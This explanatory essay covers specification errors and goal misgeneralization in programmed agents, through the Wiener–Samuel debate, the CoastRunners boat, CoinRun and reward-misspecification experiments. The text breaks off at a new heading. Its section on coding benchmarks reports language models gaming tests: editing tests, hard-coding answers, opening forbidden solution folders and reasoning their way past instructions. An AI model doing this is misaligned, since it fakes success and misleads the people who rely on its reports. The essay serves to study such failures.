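# How programmed agents get their goals, and why mistakes in those goals do more harm in open environments

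## What a programmed agent's goal is and where it comes from

A programmed agent is a computer program that chooses actions based on what it observes, in order to bring about some result. Examples include a chess program, software that places orders on a stock exchange, and a chatbot that can browse the web and send email for its user. People usually describe these programs by their goals (the chess program "is trying to win"), but the word "goal" covers several things that can differ from one another. A program has a goal only because someone wrote one into its code, trained it until its behaviour settled on one, or typed an instruction. In each case, the result can differ from what that person intended. Mathematicians and engineers have worried about this difference since at least the 1940s. How much harm it does depends on the mistake and on where the program runs; in a board game, for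 example, the harm is limited to a lost game.

### Intended, specified and learned goals

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a robot that moves a mug. Its designers want the mug in a new place within a certain time, with nothing broken on the way. This is the *intended goal*, what the designers or users want the agent to achieve. The designers can't put this goal into the robot directly, so they give it a formula, which might add points for keeping its distance from other objects and subtract points for slowness or for a mug in the wrong spot. The formula is the *specified objective*, whatever somebody wrote down or measured to stand for the intended goal. An observer can then watch the robot run and infer its *learned goal*, what the trained robot's behaviour actually aims at.

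Rudner and Toner call their three levels the ideal, design and revealed specifications. These match the terms above closely but not exactly, because the revealed specification is the observed behaviour itself, whereas a learned goal is a guess about what that behaviour aims at. The guess also has to hold in situations that nobody has observed yet.

A *specification error* is a difference between the intended goal and the specified objective. The mug formula contains one because it has no term for what is in the mug, so a robot that spills the coffee on the way loses no points. Adding that term would fix the error. An agent can also learn a different goal when the specified objective is fine, as happened with a game agent that learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and rewriting the formula does not help. It is hard to catch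 in training because two different learned goals can produce the same behaviour, and the same score, as long as conditions stay the same.

Most specified objectives contain a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. Rudner and Toner describe a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but strength is hard to measure from a résumé. The developers instead trained it on the résumés of people Amazon had hired, and it learned to give high ratings to applicants who resembled them. Since those hires were disproportionately men, it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers took several months to notice, and it is unclear how much Amazon relied on the tool.

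Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen without computers. Rudner and Toner retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin began storing litter in a corner of its pool and tearing off small pieces to hand in one at a time. The number of pieces had been a reasonable measure of cleaning until the dolphin earned fish for each one.

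### Four ways a goal gets in

The oldest method is to write the objective in code. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described the simplest game-playing machines of his day. The programmer gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and the machine added up the weights for each legal move and played the move with the highest total. The weights are a person's guess about what leads to a win, so the objective is wrong in any position where the guess is wrong. Wiener noted that checkers programs of the time were clumsy in the end game because they used one strategy throughout, and it suited a full board better than a nearly empty one.

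In reinforcement learning the designers write much less. The agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that the total goes up. What the algorithm adjusts is the *policy*, the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent turns observations into actions. In the standard formulation, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

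r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number a little below one, which makes later rewards count for less. The designers choose the rewards and the algorithm finds the policy, which may be one that no designer thought of.

A designer can get a goal wrong by forgetting a condition. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the block up and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly difficult, the agent flipped it over, which raised the bottom face. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one.

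Designers can also introduce errors through shaping rewards, the small rewards they add along the way when final success is too rare to learn from. These can change which policy is best, as with a boat-racing program that circled for points instead of finishing the race. The exception is potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in some measure of progress, so a loop back to the starting point earns no net reward (ignoring discounting).

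Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases by April 2020. They call the behaviour specification gaming, though it is also commonly known as reward hacking. They place the fault in the specification and not in the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They conclude that a better algorithm can turn a harmless mistake in the reward into a real failure, because a weak one may never find the loophole and may end up closer to what the designer wanted.

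Human feedback suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can define it. Nobody has a tidy formula for a backflip. In an experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people compared pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and several hundred such judgements were enough for the robot to learn one. The judgements do not train the robot directly. They train a *reward model*, a second program that predicts which video a person would choose, and its scores then serve as the reward. In the usual version, if the model gives scores r(A) and r(B) to two videos, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

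1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%.

The people judging an agent's behaviour can be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the person judging it. The reward model can also be wrong where the judges were right, because it has to score behaviour unlike anything they saw. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever gets high scores, including behaviour that gets them by mistake. Further rounds of feedback can correct these errors if someone notices them.

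The newest method is to tell a trained language model what to do. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, an objective that Rudner and Toner call a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving sensible responses. They then train it further, often on human feedback, to follow instructions. After that, anyone can set a goal by typing a sentence. The sentence will leave things out, and the model fills them in from its training, so an error can come from the wording, the training or a poor fit between the two. Instructions can also conflict, because text that looks like an order may come from the company that deploys the model, the person who uses it and a web page that it reads.

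A present-day agent often gets its goals from all four sources at once. A coding assistant may have learned from text, from human ratings and from a reward computed by a hand-written test program, and then receive a typed request. When it does something strange, finding which source caused the behavior can take substantial research.

Some researchers have tried to make agents depend less on a correctly written objective. Rudner and Toner explain that in inverse reward design, the agent treats its written objective as one piece of evidence about what its designers want, which makes it more cautious in unfamiliar situations. They add that neither this method nor human feedback guarantees that an agent's behaviour will match the intended goal, and that existing methods are often hard to use in practice or too expensive.

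### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960, the journal *Science* published an exchange about whether a machine can have a goal that nobody meant it to have. Wiener, a professor of mathematics at MIT and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had drafted an article on the question for the *New York Times* in 1949, but the editor turned it down. The newsletter Pessimists Archive quotes his prediction in that draft that machines would do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". *Science* printed his fuller treatment on 6 May 1960.

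Wiener used checkers programs to argue against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore stay under its maker's control. The newer programs changed the weights that their programmers had given them. From time to time they reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weights fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and played on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had written it. He concluded that the program was no longer under its maker's "completely effective control".

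Losing at checkers is harmless, so Wiener uses other examples to show the danger. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because the factory makes six months' worth of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A government trains a machine to direct a war by using a war game, since it cannot train the machine on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) presents the passage as an early account of what AI ethicists now call the value alignment problem.

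Arthur Samuel of IBM created a checkers program that learned from its own games. According to the memorial article *Arthur Samuel*, nobody did better work on making computers learn from experience between 1949 and the late 1960s. In his reply, published in *Science* on 16 September 1960 and excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will. Any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

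Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. Yet the two men agreed more than their tone suggests. In the same comments, Samuel endorsed a sentence from 1952 in which Wiener attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which they embody, and not to any independent will. That is a fair description of a specification error, such as the one in Wiener's bottle factory example.

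Samuel was right that programmed agents get their goals from people. Every trained system built so far got its goal from a reward, a set of examples, a group of human judges or a typed instruction, and people chose each of these. This means that others can inspect the source of a system's goal and hold the people who chose it responsible.

Samuel's answer is much weaker on what people can foresee. The phrase "as specified in advance" fits a program whose weights a person typed in. It does not fit a trained program, because the programmer specifies the reward and the training procedure and finds out about the policy afterwards. The term "subsidiary intentions" covers such a policy but does not help the programmer foresee it. When the robot arm flipped the Lego block, it followed rules that people had specified, in pursuit of an objective that people had specified, but no person had intended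 the flip. This case is consistent with Samuel's claim, but the claim does not help anyone prevent it. Wiener made the stronger argument on this point, using Samuel's own program as his example.

Neither man's argument quite covers goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent can pursue the wrong goal even though somebody specified the right one. Wiener compared machines to the genies and talismans of folk tales, which grant a wish exactly as worded, so the only danger in his comparison is a badly worded wish.

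### Closed and open environments

Wiener's warning about purpose applied to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. Whether an action can be undone depends on the machine's surroundings, while its speed depends partly on the machine itself. Rudner and Toner write that specification problems are unlikely to cause major harm while machine learning stays in simple, narrow uses, because people tend to catch the problems quickly and the damage is likely to be limited when they do not.

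A *closed environment* is a setting where the agent has few possible actions, their effects stay inside the setting, and a reset undoes mistakes. In an *open environment*, the agent can take actions nobody listed, affect outsiders who react, and cause effects nobody can undo. Most real settings fall between the two, and five questions help to place them.

1. **Which actions are available?** A video game accepts a handful of inputs. An agent with a web browser has no such list, and its designers rely on assumptions that they may not know they are making. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic-routing system whose designers took it for granted that the road network's software had no security holes. The agent may even be able to change its own objective. In a sealed simulator it cannot, but in the world a reward is a number on some computer, or a preference in someone's head.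 The routing system could score well by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach.
2. **Whom can the effects reach?** It may be only the people who run the agent, or its users, or people who have never heard of it.
3. **Can anyone undo the effects?** A game restarts. The factory owner still has the bottles.
4. **Do others react?** The blocks in a stacking task do not change their behaviour in response to the agent. Traders, customers and attackers do, and their reactions can shrink the original error or enlarge it.
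5. **How many copies run, and how fast?** Rudner and Toner point to the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and YouTube. Time spent on the site looks like an innocuous objective, but for some users extremist content or disinformation appears to be highly engaging. An effect of that sort can stay hidden in a test and show up only over a long period or across a very large number of users.

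A setting can be open in one respect and closed in another. On a stock exchange, an agent can do little except buy, sell and cancel, yet nearly everyone there reacts to what it does. If openness includes wide reach and permanent effects, then it is partly true by definition that mistakes do more harm in open environments. We still need real cases to find out how much more harm they do, and by which of these five routes.

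### "Keep the room at 21 degrees"

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 21 degrees to keep an office comfortable. The thermostat can only turn the heater on when its sensor reads below 20.5 and off when it reads above 21.5. The sensor reading is a proxy for comfort, and the rule leaves out the cost of fuel, the rest of the building and almost everything else people there care about. If a window jams open one January morning and the room stays at 17 degrees, the thermostat leaves the heater on all day. This wastes some gas, and the people in the room are cold until somebody forces the window shut in the evening.

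Suppose the building manager tells a software agent to "keep the room at 21 degrees", and the agent runs the heating for the whole building and has a payment card. The same window jams. The agent can send the room more heat by closing the valves to the other floors, but if the top floor is empty, the pipes there may freeze and burst. It can order electric heaters by express delivery and call out a glazier at the emergency rate, and neither fee is refundable. Tenants downstairs, whose offices have gone cold, may plug in their own heaters and trip a circuit, which leaves the agent with a bigger shortfall to make up. If the landlord runs copies of the agent in 300 buildings, they may all respond to the same cold night within the same minute and add to the load on one electricity grid. The agent could also have a new heater placed next to the sensor, which would raise the reading to 21 while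 the room stayed cold.

A good language model would probably do none of this. It might well email the manager to say that the window is stuck, which no thermostat can do, and agents are given more than one switch so that they can be useful in this way. But the six-word instruction doesn't rule out the other actions. The thermostat's setting didn't mention the pipes, the tenants or the card either, but that made no difference because its switch wasn't connected to any of them.

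## A boat-racing program that circled for points

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Players usually try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent on this score, and the agent learned to hit the same few targets over and over instead of racing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). The agent's behavior became the standard example of *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the specified objective in a way that defeats the intended goal. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) still opened with it.

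### The lagoon

OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games. Its researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course. A researcher who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

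The intended goal was to finish the race, but the specified objective was the score. The agent learned to do what the score rewarded, so this is a specification error, not goal misgeneralization. Krakovna and colleagues count the targets as shaping rewards, but OpenAI did not add them to aid training. It used a scoring system that the game's makers had built for people, who probably start a racing game already intending to race and hit the targets along the way.

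### How training leads to a loop

At the start of training, a policy chooses its actions almost at random, so the boat weaves about and occasionally hits a target. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm makes actions slightly more likely if they were followed by unusually high rewards. Suppose one boat drifts into the lagoon, hits the three targets and is still there when they reappear. That run earns more than most, so as training continues, more runs enter the lagoon and fewer go near the finish line. The algorithm then has many laps to compare, and the boat's timing improves because laps that arrive just as the targets reappear earn the most.

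An invented example shows why more training would not cure this. Say that a lap of the lagoon takes 10 steps and pays 3 points. Finishing the race takes 100 steps and pays a single bonus of 50, with nothing on the way. The discount is 0.99 per step, so a reward that arrives after n steps counts for 0.99ⁿ of its face value. (This counts one more step of waiting than the formula given earlier, which shrinks both options equally.) Circling for ever is then worth

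3 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) = 3 × 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 28.4

and finishing is worth

50 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50 × 0.366 ≈ 18.3

The best policy under this reward is to circle, and an algorithm that works perfectly will find it. The bonus would have to exceed 28.4 / 0.366, or about 78, for finishing to be the better policy. A designer who set it to 50 might well have felt safe, since that is more than sixteen times the reward for a lap.

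The boat's best plan is either to circle forever or to head straight for the finish, depending on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 50, doing one lap and then finishing is worth about 19, slightly more than heading straight there. Each further lap adds a little more, so the boat does best to keep circling. With a bonus of 100, heading straight for the finish is worth about 37, and doing a lap first lowers this to 36.

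Changing the discount doesn't help either. At 0.999, future points count for more, so the endless laps are worth more and the bonus has to exceed about 330. At 0.95, the finish is too far off to count for much, and the bonus has to exceed about 750. The required bonus is lowest, at about 77, when the discount is roughly 0.99, so a bonus of 50 is too small at every discount.

Even a bonus of 100 might fail in practice, because the algorithm learns only from rewards the boat receives, and a boat that has settled into circling the lagoon may never reach the finish line. Replacing the target points with potential-based shaping would avoid both problems, because the boat would earn reward for every metre towards the finish and roughly none for a lap of the lagoon.

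### Why the harm stayed small

Clark and Amodei called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game. It was harmless because the agent could only work the game's controls, and the boats it rammed were part of the game. The fault was also obvious to anyone who watched a replay, though it would not have been from the score alone. OpenAI could add a bonus for finishing, or raise one that was too small, and run the training again, which would take some computer time.

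Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to avoid such errors. An agent could imitate recorded human races, in which nearly everybody heads for the finish. People could rate its runs, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. It could also train on many similar games and infer from them what a racing game normally rewards. But they warned that an agent trained this way on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor fault even where the stakes are higher.

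### Nine rewards made faulty on purpose

The boat is a single case, so it can't show whether a better agent would have done more damage with the same faulty score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by writing nine faulty rewards for four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars on a road and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. In the COVID simulation, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightens or loosens social-distancing rules each day. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane, and in the blood glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

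For each faulty reward, the researchers also wrote a *true reward* to represent the intended goal. They trained agents on the faulty reward and scored them on the true one. To get agents of different ability, they mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

They sorted the faults into three kinds. In a *misweighting*, the reward includes the right considerations but gives one too much or too little weight. In an *ontological* fault, the reward uses a different quantity from the right one, such as average speed instead of travel time. In a fault of *scope*, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

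| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
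| COVID | Too small a penalty for health costs | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No term for political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Medical risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. True reward fell in only one of the four cases of misweighting and in three of the four cases with ontological faults, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to rank the kinds of fault by how much harm they do.

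In the traffic case, the agent is scored on average speed. Cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. The behaviour switched in larger networks, which learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. As an invented example, suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and all ten slow to 24 metres per second, the average speed is 24. If it stops and the other nine continue at 30, the average is 27, so the agent scores higher even though one car never leaves the ramp.

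In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues also got this result by keeping the network the same size and giving the agent finer control over acceleration. The faulty reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. This test is the most relevant to open environments, because the only change was that the agent had more actions to choose from. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. That reward looks harmless in the table, and a designer who stopped checking early would have missed the decline.

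A faulty reward can be harmless even when the agent is capable, as happened in one experiment with the game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their score. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could not crash and did not need to shoot.

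Two of the five failures are less convincing than the three traffic failures because they depend on whose goal we take as the intended one. The larger COVID networks brought in restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They count as failures because the true reward includes a penalty for the political damage of restricting people before an outbreak is visible. In the glucose case, the larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency-room visit at $1,350, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. That is a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but many doctors would prefer the faulty reward to the true one.

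Checking that a proxy rises and falls with the true reward does not reliably catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues ran this check on agents from the first 1% of training and again on fully trained ones. In most cases the correlation was strong both times, though somewhat weaker after training, and reward hacking happened anyway. The correlation was negative only in the traffic case with average speed. Laidlaw bases his definition of reward hacking on this sort of failure, in which pursuing the proxy takes the agent outside a familiar range of behaviour, where it does worse at the true objective. His remedy balances pursuing the proxy against staying close to that familiar behaviour.

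Because these shifts are sudden, tests of a small agent give little warning of how a larger one will behave once deployed. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would score 50%. Each of their three main detectors reached 88% or 89% on its best task but fell below 60% on at least one other.

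The researchers ran all of these experiments in simulators, where they had planted the faults and could look up the true reward. The results support the claim that greater ability can turn a tolerable error into a bad one in a closed environment, but they cannot show how much harm such errors would do in an open one.

### Language models on coding tests

The same behaviour is common in language models that write software. A program's tests are a proxy for whether the program works, and a coding agent can often read the tests and sometimes edit them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what models do when the tests are wrong. They took problems from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (real bugs in larger software projects), and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one puzzle, the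 correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. In one task, the tests required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any text.

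Newer models still do this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to 89 programming and command-line tasks. Software recorded when an agent opened those files. The paper tested five recent models with no warning, with a general request to avoid unintended ways of solving the task, and with more specific instructions, the last of which told the agent not to read the folder.

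| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The first column probably overstates the problem. Roth and colleagues write that agents were told in a note in the folder not to explore it, but the note as printed only describes the contents. An agent that opens an unlocked folder in its own workspace has not clearly broken a rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them. The second column is better evidence, because by then the agents had been given a request they could refuse. In some of their working notes, they look for reasons not to follow it. Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether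 the reference solution might be the forbidden shortcut, then concluded that copying it was valid problem-solving.

How often language models cheat varies widely between tests. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two other tests. The models cheated on 78–100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of the tasks in *EvilGenie* (2025), where an agent can hard-code the answers or edit the test files. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the planted-folder test and least often on ImpossibleBench. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in data-analysis tasks, 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents counted as reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 somewhat older models on multi-step tasks and found rates from 0% to 13.9%.

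The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to cheat. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. V3, which learned mainly from examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, cheated in 13.9%. Their training also differed in other ways, so this single comparison is only suggestive. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The cheating rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier value. It rose far more on coding tasks than on others, which would be explained by the large share of coding problems in that training.

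Pan and colleagues' larger networks cheated more, but it is less clear that more capable language models do. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, draws no general conclusion about scale from comparisons between models. That caution seems right, since developers also train their newer models not to cheat.

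Cheating can also spoil measurements of ability, as it did with the boat. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, and about ten times as long when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is far longer than any task in the test, since the longest take a person about a day.

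In a closed test, testers can greatly reduce cheating once they know where the loophole is. Thaman removed 87.7% of the cheating by tightening the test environment, with no loss of successful work. Zhong and colleagues gave models a way to stop and ask for a human, and GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary problems. General warnings are less effective, and in *BAITBENCH*, prompts that asked agents to produce valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic of their conditions, because a designer can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet.

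## A game agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to jump over obstacles and dodge monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns reward, so the specified objective matches the intended goal, unlike in the boat race, where the agent could score well without finishing. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with this reward for the coin and then moved the coin. The agent ran past it to the end of the level, which makes this a case of goal misgeneralization.

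### The experiment

The agent's only input was the pixels on the screen. Langosco and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, using a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, as in the standard game. For the test, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the wall. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

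An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was visible behind the agent.

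Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that could not see it. In a similar comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The coin may have slightly influenced the agent in the first version, but all three teams found that the agent mostly ran right regardless.

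### Why the reward did not favour the coin

| Level | Reward for going to the coin | Reward for running to the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| Test: coin somewhere else | 10 | 0, unless the agent hits the coin on the way |

On every training level, going to the coin and running to the right-hand end lead the agent to the same spot and earn the same 10 points, so the reward does not favor either behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) introduces the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for this situation. Training on another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, and neither would making the coin worth 1,000 points.

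Something other than the reward must therefore determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier. An agent can run right without knowing what a coin looks like, and it can make progress on every step, whereas the coin gives a reward only once, at the end. The design of the network and the training algorithm can also bias the agent towards some features over others. In one maze game, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials (leaving out cases where the red line was in its way). Even a person could not have told from the training mazes whether colour or shape mattered.

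The agent's skills carried over to the test because the training levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, though the coin was always in the same place. An agent trained on identical levels would probably have memorised a sequence of moves and failed at everything in a new level.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering, even though its instructions were to answer once it had the values of all the variables.

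### How many levels it takes to fix

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more randomness reduced it further. Armstrong's agent missed the coin in about 41% of random-coin levels. At that rate, this surprisingly small change would make an agent that always ran right miss the coin in only about 0.8% of its training levels. Shah and colleagues solved the problem in their version by placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agent then went to the coin wherever it was.

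Other games need more variety in training. In another of Langosco's mazes, a mouse was supposed to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and it learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the mouse still went by location. It stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose scores on each level run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels give different rewards for the intended goal and the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then scores at most α below the best possible average, or 0.01 below if one level in 100 separates the goals. In practice, training always stops a little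 short of the best possible score, and if it stops 0.01 or more short, it can produce this agent. The proof shows only that this can happen, because it does not model which goals are easier for a network to learn.

To fix this, they change which levels the agent trains on. They define *regret* as the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there but can be as high as 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. The second program therefore keeps choosing levels like these, until a mouse that ignores the cheese loses a large part of its score. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within some margin of the lowest achievable, then its average score on any mix of levels in the game is within that same margin of the best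 possible.

They tested this in three maze games, varying the share of levels that separated the goals from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training produced the wrong goal in two of the games until that share reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached about 1%. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal at 1%. The best of them did so in all three games at every share tested above zero.

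That method used the exact best score for each level, which is rarely available in practice. When the second program had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, one method did worse than standard training in the most complex game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The approach also relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels, and on the second program finding or creating those levels.

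Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward there. A method called ACE then produced two guesses at the reward, which both fitted the training levels but differed on the new ones. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further practice on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without the person's choice, it pursued both guesses at once and got the coin in 65.42%. Both figures are better than 59.13%, but ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The agent also still had to see the new conditions before adapting to them.

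*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an agent that plans by setting itself targets is less likely to pursue a wrong goal if one of its components can reject unsuitable targets. A component that only checked whether the agent could reach a target would not have helped in CoinRun, because the agent could reach the right-hand wall.

### An agent that followed its partner

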